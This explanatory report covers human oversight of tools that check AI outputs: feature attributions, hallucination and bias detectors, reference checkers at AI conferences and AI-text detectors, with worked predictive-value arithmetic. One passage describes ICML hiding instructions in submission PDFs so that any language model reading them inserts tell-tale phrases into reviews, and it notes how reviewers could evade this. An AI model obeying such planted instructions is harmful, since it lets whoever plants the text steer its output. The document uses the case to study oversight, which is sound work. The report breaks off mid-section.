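# Human oversight of automated tools that explain AI outputs, flag hallucinations, detect bias and protect privacy

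## What the checking tools do and what is asked of their reviewers

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly check it with other software. A checking tool examines an AI system's output or behaviour and produces a report, which may be an explanation of the output, a flag (a notice that an item may be faulty), a score, or a copy of a document with personal details removed. A reviewer, such as a nurse, a loan officer or a journal editor, then has to decide what to do about the report.

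This kind of review is one form of human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require such oversight. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that it works well at present, arguing that companies and policymakers tell users to audit outputs and double-check claims but give them almost nothing to do it with. Checking tools are an obvious way to fill that gap, but they also make mistakes, and a reviewer who knows a tool is running may look at the work differently.

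### Four kinds of tool

An explanation tool gives reasons for an output. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, for example, the tool takes in the application and the model and lists how much each input, such as existing debts or income, raised or lowered the score. This kind of explanation, which assigns each input a share of the output, is called a feature attribution. The Shapley method, a popular way to calculate the shares, goes through every combination of inputs. Suppose the average applicant scores 60 points, and this applicant would score 40 if only their debts were known, 65 if only their income were known, and 50 if both were known. Debts lower the score by 20 points if they are added first and by 15 if they are added after income, so their share is the average, −17.5. Income raises the score by 5 points if it is added first and by 10 if it is added after debts, so its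 share is +7.5. The two shares add up to −10, the gap between this applicant's score and the average. Other tools provide a written explanation instead of numbers, in which a model gives reasons for its advice in ordinary language.

Hallucination detectors look for invented or unsupported content that an AI model has presented as fact. For example, when a tenant asks a chatbot to summarise a forty-page lease, the detector searches the lease for a passage that supports each sentence of the summary. It flags a sentence about a 90-day notice period because the lease contains no such term. Sometimes there is no source text to compare with. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes interfaces that instead highlight the words to which the model gave a low probability.

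Bias detection requires data on many decisions. For example, an employer might give the tool a year of results from its screening software, along with each applicant's sex. If the software passed 200 of 400 men and 120 of 300 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The tool reports an impact ratio of 0.8, which is the women's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, in this case men. The ratio does not identify which of the 180 rejected women, if any, should have passed.

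A privacy tool changes the record itself, removing or replacing details that could identify a person. This is called de-identification. In a clinic letter, for example, the tool replaces the patient's name, birth date and street with neutral labels. A reviewer can quickly see what the tool replaced, but has to read the whole letter to find any identifying details it missed.

### Where the tool sits and who reads its report

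An organisation can run a checking tool while testing an AI system before release. The developers and whoever approves the launch see the report. They have the widest choice of responses, since they can retrain the system, narrow its use or drop it. However, they are reviewing test cases, and real cases may differ.

The tool can also filter each output before it reaches the people the system serves. Often the software blocks the answer or attaches a warning without anyone reading the tool's report at the time. In other set-ups, the filter holds doubtful items in a queue for a reviewer to release, correct or discard. That reviewer may never see the items the filter let through.

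When the tool is used as a decision aid, its output appears on the same screen as the AI system's advice. The doctor or caseworker reviews one case at a time and can accept, change or reject the advice. Managers, outside auditors or a regulator read periodic audits, which cover months of past decisions. They can order changes and reopen old cases, but the original decisions have already had their effect. Bias detection fits most naturally in these audits or before release, because a selection rate can only be calculated over many decisions.

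*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes monitoring from intervention. Monitoring requires knowing what the system is doing, what the risks are and which responses are available, while intervention requires the power to stop or change an output, including the time and resources to do so. A reviewer's position tends to provide one at the expense of the other. An auditor has evidence about thousands of cases but can no longer stop any of them, while a reviewer at a filter can stop an output but has only that output to judge by.

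More human review does not always help, because users who must approve one prompt after another develop what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) proposes that engineers choose, for each piece of work, how an AI output may enter it. The options include a fixed check that a computer can repeat, a gate with a statistically measured error rate, and the judgement of an authorised person. Engineers also decide in advance what happens when the evidence falls short. In a trial on a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing, an AI-written design program was accepted because it passed all 23 fixed checks. Some of the later stress figures looked favourable but lacked the agreed evidence that the calculation had settled, so they went to an engineer to judge. Tan ran the trial, which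 covered only one case.

Statistical gates take many trials to justify. Tan notes that if a gate lets through no faulty item in *n* independent trials, one can claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and the result holds only for the system and the kind of cases tested.

### How many organisations do this

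*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) provides recent figures that do not come from vendors. It is a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them use AI. Of the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 94% have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and around half reported periodic reviews. About 22% use AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, under rules that require a person to approve certain actions.

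Firms also know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. In the survey reported in Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 77% of respondents said they understood their own AI systems in depth, but only 24% said so of systems they had bought in, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Checking tools bought from outside suppliers pose the same problem.

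The better figures on the tools themselves are two years older and come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which drew on 118 firms. Among those using AI, 81% had some explanation method; 72% used feature importance, a general ranking of the inputs, and 64% used Shapley values. For data ethics, bias and fairness, 34% of respondents had practices specific to AI and another 40% applied their general ones. For data privacy and security, 19% had AI-specific practices and 66% applied general ones. These figures count any firm that has a method or practice, which is a much lower bar than having a reviewer who reads the reports and acts on them. The regulators present the 2026 results as evidence about the firms that took part, and caution against close comparison between years.

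### What a flag is worth

Four quantities describe how a flagging tool performs. The detection rate (DR) is the share of faulty items that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Prevalence (*p*) is the share of all items that are faulty, and depends on the material rather than the tool. The reviewer, who has a flag on the desk and wants to know whether to believe it, needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged items that are really faulty:

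PPV = DR × p / (DR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

If a tool with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% checks 1,000 items, 100 of them faulty, it flags 90 of the faulty items and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so the PPV is 90/180, or 50%. If only 10 of the 1,000 items are faulty, the same tool flags 9 faulty items and 99 sound ones, and the PPV drops to about 8%. It drops because faults are rarer and false flags now far outnumber true ones, although the tool's error rates are unchanged. The same arithmetic applies to software that checks conference papers for invented references.

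Unflagged items can also be faulty. In the first example, 10 of the 820 unflagged items are faulty, or 1.2%. This is still much lower than the 10% chance of a fault in an unchecked item.

### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or discounting it when it is right. Passi and colleagues trace both to misjudging who is better at the task: people over-rely when they overrate the system or underrate themselves, and under-rely when they do the reverse.

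Behind much over-reliance lies automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring advice, quotes a standard definition that divides the resulting mistakes in two. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong flag or wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person misses a fault because the tool did not flag it. For a flagging tool the possibilities are these:

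| Tool's report | The item is really | Reviewer goes along with the tool | Reviewer goes against the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Faulty | Fault caught | Under-reliance: the fault gets through |
| Flag | Sound | Over-reliance: error of commission | Sound item kept |
| No flag | Faulty | Over-reliance: error of omission | Reviewer catches the fault unaided |
| No flag | Sound | Sound item kept | Under-reliance: needless objection |

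Low positive predictive value (PPV) can easily lead reviewers to under-rely on a tool. A reviewer who has found that eleven of the last twelve flags were false alarms has some reason to stop opening them, and will then miss the correct flags too.

The third row is the more troublesome one. Without a checking tool, the reviewer has only the AI system's output to trust or doubt. With one, the reviewer also has to decide whether to trust the tool's verdict on that output, including when it flags nothing. An unflagged item can seem to have been cleared because it went through a check, even though nobody has vouched for it.

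*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which software alerted participants to errors in drug prescriptions. Participants made 58.8% fewer prescribing errors overall when the software was correct, but 86.6% more when it was incorrect. Some of the increase came from people acting on false alerts. But when the software failed to flag a real error, participants also missed 28.7% more errors than a comparison group with no alerts at all. If they had checked as carefully as that group, the missing alerts would not have led to more errors. Many of the errors they missed were serious, and some were potentially lethal.

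The same figures support using such tools. If both overall percentages are changes from the same unaided baseline, and all errors are equally serious, the software does more good than harm as long as it is wrong in fewer than about two cases in five. Most organisations would hope to do better than that. The experiment tested alerts about people's own prescriptions, so it applies to AI-written text or AI advice only by analogy.

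Other medical evidence supports this. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. People are also least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. A tool's good record can therefore make its reviewers less watchful. Errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, are not rare either. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. As a result, one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs.

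The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence that an output is sound when the checking tool resembles the system it checks. Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 language models and found that their errors overlapped substantially. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even across different makers. If one language model writes a summary and another checks it, the second may well miss the mistakes the first tends to make.

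Passi and colleagues report a distinction by the researchers Fok and Weld between two standards for judging over-reliance. Under an outcome-graded standard, every accepted error counts as over-reliance. Under a strategy-graded standard, relying on the tool is reasonable if it could be expected to do better than the person. Someone who is right 60% of the time therefore follows a good strategy by deferring to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the system fails. By that standard, a busy reviewer may be right to leave the 820 unflagged items alone, though whether the ten faults among them are acceptable depends on their consequences. Over-reliance can also be partial, as when someone accepts an AI-written summary that is only mostly correct.

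### Ability and willingness to object

Two reviewers can miss the same fault for different reasons. One cannot tell it from sound work; the other has a suspicion but thinks it too weak to act on. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out signals from noise, keeps these apart. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work. The calculation starts from the reviewer's hit rate *H*, the share of faulty items the reviewer objects to, and false-alarm rate *FA*, the share of sound items the reviewer objects to:

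d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here *z* turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a reviewer can tell faulty cases from sound ones, and is zero for someone who guesses. The criterion, *c*, is higher for reviewers who want more evidence before objecting.

In a hypothetical test, three reviewers each check 100 faulty items and 100 sound ones. The first objects to 84 of the faulty items and 16 of the sound ones. The second, who is reluctant to object, objects to 50 and 2. The third, who objects at the slightest doubt, objects to 98 and 50. All three have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally able to tell faulty items from sound ones, but their criteria are roughly 0, 1 and −1. The second and third reviewers have the same accuracy, 148 right out of 200, although the second misses 50 faults and the third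 only two. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the design of an AI aid may shift a person's evidence threshold in this way while the usual accuracy figures stay level.

How willing should a reviewer be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the threshold that maximises expected value:

β* = [Pr(sound) / Pr(faulty)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

The reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one. V_CR and V_H are the values of correctly accepting a sound item and of catching a fault, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and of a miss. The threshold β* is higher when faults are rare and lower when C_M is large.

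*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that once a checking tool has reported, the best policy uses two thresholds, a lower one for flagged items and a higher one for unflagged ones. In the example with 100 faults in 1,000 items, and with both kinds of mistake equally serious, the threshold without a tool is 9. It falls to 1 for flagged items, since half of them are faulty, and rises to 81 for unflagged items, which include 810 sound items and 10 faulty ones. Reviewers are therefore right to relax somewhat over unflagged items, but they relax too much if they overestimate the tool's detection rate or forget how serious a miss is. If a miss is 81 times as serious as a needless objection, the threshold for unflagged items falls to 1.

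Telling reviewers to be more critical may move only their criterion, so that they catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. Raising their sensitivity takes better evidence or more skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* explains this in terms of cues, the signs of a fault that must reach the reviewer in time and that the reviewer must be able to notice. Someone who sees a flagged sentence about a notice period but cannot open the lease has almost no evidence for judging it, however willing they are to object.

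*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points to cases in which human operators caught a machine's errors, but finds that training and confidence scores do not consistently help them do so. It also raises a more basic difficulty, which is that many AI systems are built in the hope that they will decide better than human experts, yet humans are expected to notice when they decide badly.

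Measuring a reviewer's ability takes care because a realistic test contains few faults. A reviewer who catches all four faults in a test has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′, the measure of sensitivity, infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit to the hits and one to the number of faults, giving 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends estimating sensitivity across several such tests.

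## Invented references at AI conferences

Research papers list the earlier work they cite so that readers can trace their claims. Language models, the kind of AI that writes text, sometimes invent entries for these lists. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI writing and invented references, published a scan of 4,841 papers that a leading AI conference, NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), had accepted for its 2025 meeting. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 invented references in 53 papers. One reference credited a real paper to "John Doe and Jane Smith", and two others gave "Firstname Lastname" as an author. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026).

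Invented references ought to be one of the easier AI faults to check. Testing a general factual claim can take expert knowledge, but a cited paper either exists or does not, and anyone can search for it. In 2026 several conferences began to check references with software. (Courts have a similar problem with invented cases in legal filings.)

### How a reference checker works

The checker first extracts the references. A PDF records where words sit on the page but not which ones form a title or an author's name, so the software has to find the reference list, divide it into entries and label the parts of each. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from computational-linguistics conferences for invented references. In their trials, one extraction program sometimes recovered only about 10 references from a paper with 50, because the list ran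 over several pages.

Extraction errors can distort a whole study. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, retracted the project's earlier finding that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. Most of that figure came from errors in extracting references from PDF files. For example, the software added extra characters to the end of valid DOIs, the permanent codes that identify publications. When İlter took the references from the papers' source files instead, only 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) turned out to be invented. None of the earlier flags that İlter could trace pointed to any of those 13. The first version had extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the invented references.

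Next, the checker looks up each reference in several databases. No database covers everything, so the outcome depends on how the checker combines their results. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, compared rules for doing this on the same three databases. Flagging a reference if its title was missing from at least one database caught 83.5% of the faulty references, but also flagged 72.9% of the real ones. Flagging it only if its title was missing from all three flagged just 4.9% of the real references, but caught only 25.1% of the faulty ones, because many faulty references carry the title of a real paper.

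Databases can also mislead even a checker that combines them sensibly. If one is down and returns nothing, a badly designed checker treats this as evidence that the paper does not exist. Some databases take weeks or months to add new papers. Others list papers that were never written. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for one such paper, on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Published papers have cited it.

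The checker then compares the reference with the closest record it has found. A common measure of how similar two titles are is

similarity = 1 − d / L

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and *L* is the length of the longer title. Sakai and colleagues counted a similarity of 0.9 or more as a match, which allows six changes in a 60-character title. This works for spelling mistakes but not for translations. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, or ICLR, found that its checker flagged real papers with non-English titles that authors had translated into English.

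Comparing only titles has the opposite weakness, since it accepts references that pair a real title with invented authors. Nine of the 13 invented references in İlter's audit combined details of real publications into one that does not exist. Two carried the correct identification number of the paper they distorted, so looking up the number seemed to confirm them. An automatic comparison of author lists flagged only two of the nine.

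Finally, the checker flags references that have no good match or whose details conflict with the record. Sakai and colleagues checked by hand the 2,950 papers with at least one flag and confirmed an invented reference in 295. Papers with more flags were more likely to contain one. The share was only about 5% for papers with a single flag, 41% for those with three and 61% for those with four, and all ten papers with nine or more flags contained an invented reference. Extraction errors can cause false flags, but they rarely occur several times in the same paper. However, 199 of the 295 papers had only one or two flags, so reviewers who skipped such papers to save time would have missed two-thirds of the cases.

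### What ICLR and ACL did with the flags

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. Its programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, reported that the checker had a "significant false positive rate" and did not let it decide anything. Area chairs, who each oversee a group of submissions, checked the flagged references first. The programme chairs then checked all of them again, so at least three people examined every paper with a flagged reference. If the programme chairs confirmed that a reference was invented, they desk-rejected the paper (turned it down without the usual decision based on reviews). Authors could appeal.

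ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions, about 4%, for violations of all kinds. The chairs said invented references partly explain why this number was higher than in past years, but they did not publish how many references the checker flagged, how many flags the reviewers dismissed or how many appeals succeeded. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate the checker's positive predictive value (PPV).

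Everyone who checked a reference knew that the software had flagged it, which may have made them more likely to agree. But they could look for the paper themselves and did not have to rely on the tool's report, which makes this kind of review workable. The appeal brought in the author, who usually knows best which work they meant to cite.

ACL checked references later in the process. Reviewers had already noticed many non-existent references in submissions, and the organisers had desk-rejected those submissions. During final checks of papers accepted for its 2026 meeting, ACL ran an automated system and found over 100 papers that cited non-existent literature. Programme chairs and senior area chairs examined every flagged citation and rejected the papers, although they knew that some authors might already have made travel plans. The ACL executive later ruled that these papers must go through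 the normal resubmission process, so authors cannot regain acceptance just by correcting the reference list.

The programme chairs defended the penalties by arguing that a citation is a formal claim about another work, that authors must confirm each one, and that invented references spread when later papers copy them. A few months earlier, Sakai and colleagues had argued against immediate penalties. They pointed out that an invented entry can come from a database or reference-management software, so it does not prove that the authors used AI. They also thought that conferences should not punish authors after accepting a paper for its substance, and should encourage corrections instead. A case on GPTZero's list supports them. One NeurIPS team explained that it had made a mistake in generating a reference, and supplied the real work it had meant to cite.

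Both sides agree that authors should have looked at the sources, but they disagree about the penalty. A reviewer who checks a flag can confirm that the cited paper does not exist. This does not settle the penalty, because it does not show whether the authors were dishonest, careless or misled by a database, or whether the error affects their argument.

### How accurate the checkers are

Neither conference has published error rates for its software, but researchers have tested other checkers. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 sound references, the fewest of the five, but missed 15 of the faulty ones. The references came from three documents, so these rates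 are rough.

HALLMARK is a much larger test, with 2,526 references. Of these, 1,036 are real, mostly from machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, and 1,490 are faulty. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty ones by altering real references. They also had a language model invent some, wrote some by hand to slip past checkers, and collected 108 from actual incidents. The faulty references cover 14 types of error, some of which take a person more work to find than others. A reviewer can catch a DOI that leads nowhere with one lookup, but has to compare several fields to notice that a reference gives a real paper another paper's authors. A title that differs from a real one by a word or two is even harder to catch.

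Kim and colleagues ran 13 independent tools on 1,119 of these references. One looked up DOIs, and the other twelve were language models without access to databases. Their false positive rates ranged from 0.043 to 0.702. Giving the model GPT-5.1 access to databases raised its detection rate from 0.837 to 0.967, but also raised its false positive rate from 0.411 to 0.478, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of the real references from the main test but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended.

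The best results came from a cascade of two tools. A rule-based program, bibtex-updater, settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could search databases. References that neither could settle counted as flagged. The cascade had a detection rate of 0.990 and a false positive rate of 0.037. However, Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the program's checks partly match the errors they chose to include. They therefore treat these results as an upper bound and leave the cascade out of their ranking.

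Suppose a conference checks 10,000 references and 1% of them are invented, so that there are 100 invented references and 9,900 sound ones. With the rates measured for Claude Opus 4.7, a detection rate of 0.906 and a false positive rate of 0.154, the tool flags about 91 invented references and 1,525 sound ones:

PPV = (0.906 × 0.01) / (0.906 × 0.01 + 0.154 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06

Only about 6% of its flags are correct. The cascade flags 99 invented references and 366 sound ones, so its PPV is about 21%. The same calculation for other tools gives:

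| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate | Invented references flagged (of 100) | Sound references flagged (of 9,900) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 0.218 | 0.043 | 22 | 426 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 48 | 495 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 91 | 1,525 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 84 | 4,069 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 91 | 6,950 | 1% |
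| bibtex-updater alone | 0.820 | 0.051 | 82 | 505 | 14% |
| Cascade | 0.990 | 0.037 | 99 | 366 | 21% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 catch almost the same number of invented references, but DeepSeek-V3.2 raises more than four times as many false flags. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher PPV than either because it rarely flags anything, but it misses half of the invented references. Which model is best depends on how many flags reviewers have time to check and how much harm a missed invented reference does.

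The problem looks worse when counted by paper rather than by reference. The median paper in the study by Sakai and colleagues had 39 references. If false flags were independent, a false positive rate of 0.037 would produce at least one in about 77% of papers of that length whose references were all sound. In practice, false flags probably cluster in papers with unusual formatting or many very recent sources. Sakai and colleagues' own checker flagged 0.55% of references, partly because it checked only those that mentioned certain venues, but it still flagged one paper in six.

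### How common invented references are

The 1% in the example may be too high. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) checked accepted papers from four conferences and found rates usually below 1%. At the 0.14% rate in İlter's audit, the cascade's PPV would be under 4%. Submissions may contain more invented references than these published papers and preprints, since reviewers filter out some of the worst papers.

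Estimates for the same conference also differ widely. GPTZero confirmed invented references in about 1% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers it scanned, while Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely cases in roughly 5% of that year's papers. GPTZero may have missed or left out some, since it presented its count of 100 as a minimum. Russinovich and colleagues may have counted too many, since they used RefChecker, which wrongly flagged half of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's small test. But they also ran a web search for unresolved cases and ignored minor errors, which should have removed many false flags.

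The rise in invented references is clearer than how common they are. Sakai and colleagues confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Badalova and Mayr cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found invented references in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 by early 2026. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. Most of the references that had looked suspicious in that study were ordinary citation mistakes or valid variants.

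### Real papers with wrong details

Some faulty references point to a paper that exists but give the wrong conference or leave out some authors. Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types are of this kind, and they make up about a quarter of its faulty references. A programme chair deciding whether to reject a paper might not count any of these as inventions, though a copy editor would want to know about all of them.

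Kim and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring 20 tool configurations in different ways. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when they are no better than chance. The cascade came first with 0.941 when every faulty reference counted as a hallucination, and bibtex-updater alone scored 0.738. When flagging a real paper with wrong details counted as a false accusation, the cascade fell to 0.668 and bibtex-updater took first place with 0.688. Sixteen of the 20 configurations changed rank. The cascade lost more because it flags nearly all real papers with wrong details, while bibtex-updater flags about 60% of them.

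Conferences define hallucinated references differently. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, told its area chairs in 2026 to count a reference as hallucinated only if they could find no document with a similar title. A wrong venue or a swapped author list did not count. ICLR also acted on "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", and ACL gave no definition. Reviewers at ICLR and ICML could therefore check the same flagged reference, find the same real paper and reach opposite decisions. A tool's published error rates are of limited use to a conference whose definition differs from the one used to measure them.

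Error rates also change over time. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026 with the same instructions and references. Its detection rate rose from 0.752 to 0.906, but its false positive rate doubled from 0.072 to 0.154. They attribute the difference to changes in the online service behind the model's name. If 1% of references are invented, the share of flags that are correct (PPV) falls from about 10% to 6%. An organisation that tested the tool only in May would not know about the extra false flags.

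Results from using another AI model to check the flags are discouraging. GPT-5.1 relied too little on the findings of bibtex-updater, often contradicting them when it received them as evidence. It caught 48% of the references with swapped author lists, whereas bibtex-updater alone caught 98.5%. Kim and colleagues also had three language models vote on 52 real papers that the benchmark had at first wrongly labelled as invented. The majority vote was correct for only about a third of them.

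### Detecting AI-written text

The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, tried to enforce a different kind of rule. People had to write the papers themselves and could use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". On the NeurIPS (2026) blog, the track's chairs explained that AI-generated text can be slick but depart from what the authors meant, which leaves reviewers to check it. They also said that credit is a problem when it is unclear whose ideas a paper contains. Some authors may use AI responsibly and check every line, but readers cannot tell, and the chairs did not think they could rely on authors' declarations when so many papers seemed to break the rule.

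They used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to find these papers. Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags windows above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. On these default settings, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%. A paper with that score may still include human writing, because a flagged window can contain both human and AI text.

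The chairs therefore tried smaller windows, which separate human passages from AI passages more finely but give the detector less text to analyze. With windows of about 100 words, the share of submissions scoring 90% or more dropped from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% dropped from 28.2% to 2.2%. The detector also missed more AI text. On ten papers generated by ChatGPT, the average score was 100% with the default windows, 91% with 100-word windows and 62% with 50-word windows, where none of the ten reached 90%. The chairs settled on 100 words as a compromise.

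They rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, normally with no appeal. Of these, 77 had scored at least 90%. Another 79 had scored at least 80% and had an author with several single-author submissions or with another desk-rejected paper. The remaining 22 had scored at least 50%, and their authors had either declared that they used no AI or made no declaration. Another 123 submissions, with scores between 80% and 90%, faced rejection unless their authors could show that they had followed the rule. The authors had to provide an online version history from before and after the use of AI, and an analysis showing that the AI had added no substance.

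The chairs tested whether the detector, Pangram, wrongly flags human writing. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before the release of ChatGPT, scored 50% or more. The chairs also had an AI model edit or rewrite ten passages from that conference in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permitted uses such as proofreading, but it flagged those after clearly forbidden uses. Ten passages is a small sample, though. A detector that makes no mistakes on ten translated passages, for example, could still wrongly flag up to about 26% of translated text.

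The procedure is open to other objections. Submitting several papers alone may be a reason to look more closely at an author, but is weak evidence about who wrote a particular text. The published rule asked authors to declare their use of AI but not to keep a version history, so some honest authors may have had none to show, although the chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence. Most importantly, the authors with the highest scores had no ordinary way to contest them. ICLR, by contrast, offered an appeal even after several people had confirmed that a cited paper did not exist. The NeurIPS chairs acknowledged that responsible authors are "often indistinguishable" from the others. They answered that the research community should not have to bear the burden of making finer distinctions, and that authors who use AI heavily should document what they do.

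Authorship is harder to confirm than a missing paper. Anyone can search for a cited paper, and an author can disprove a false flag by sending a link. But the evidence of how someone wrote a text is private, and the finished text could be the same whether or not they used AI. A reviewer checking a flagged passage has little evidence except its style, which the detector has already judged, and a second detector adds another estimate of the same kind. ICLR's 2026 policy took this into account. Area chairs received the results of AI-text detectors as a reason to look closer, but the conference acted only if they found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references.

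ICML obtained firmer evidence of AI use, though in reviews rather than papers. Some of its reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid text in the PDF of each submission, instructing any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person then checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

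This identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own work considered, and ICML rejected 497 papers they had submitted. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one wrong flag among the reviews at 0.0001. The reviewers had agreed to use no AI at all, so the phrases were direct evidence of a breach, and nobody had to judge how much the AI had contributed. However, the method catches only careless users. Word of it got out early in the review period, and anyone could avoid detection by removing the instruction or rewriting the AI's text. It also works only when the organisers control the document that people give to the AI, and they do not control it when authors write their own papers.

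### Papers that no tool flagged

ICLR, ACL and ICML all have people confirm the software's flags, which protects against false accusations. None of them describes a separate check of the papers or reviews that the software passed. Peer reviewers read the papers, but they had also read the 53 NeurIPS papers on GPTZero's list. Sakai and colleagues explain that an invented reference usually appears among real ones, where only someone who knows that exact topic is likely to notice it.

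In İlter's audit, the first automatic pass put 49 references into the categories meant to capture inventions, but these included only five of the 13 invented references. The other eight had titles similar to those of real papers, so the software had classed them as partial matches. İlter found them by also reviewing the partial matches, 326 references in all. That review did not cover the 8,645 references that the software had verified, so there may be more inventions.

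Checking a random sample of unflagged references would be slow, because so few are invented. In the example of 10,000 references, Claude Opus 4.7 leaves 9 invented references among nearly 8,400 unflagged ones, about one in 900. It makes more sense to look where failures are likely. Eleven of the 13 invented references in İlter's audit were in two papers, so a reviewer who confirms one should check the rest of that paper's references. A person should also look at any paper from which the software extracts few or no references, since most or all of its references have not been checked.

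Authors are in the best position to do this work because they know which sources they meant to cite. They can dismiss a false flag quickly and may recognise a wrong entry that the software misses. Sakai and colleagues recommend giving them checking tools to use before they submit. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each.

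## Truth scores and the people who use them

A reference checker can look up whether a cited paper exists. Most of what a language model writes, such as a drug dose, a date or a remark about what a contract allows, cannot be looked up this way, so checking tools estimate how likely each statement is to be correct and report the estimate as a score. Even a quite accurate score can be of little help to the reviewer.

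### Three ways to score a statement

One approach, which needs no outside information, is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed this measure to catch wrong answers that change arbitrarily between attempts. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

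The tool collects perhaps ten answers and sorts them into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

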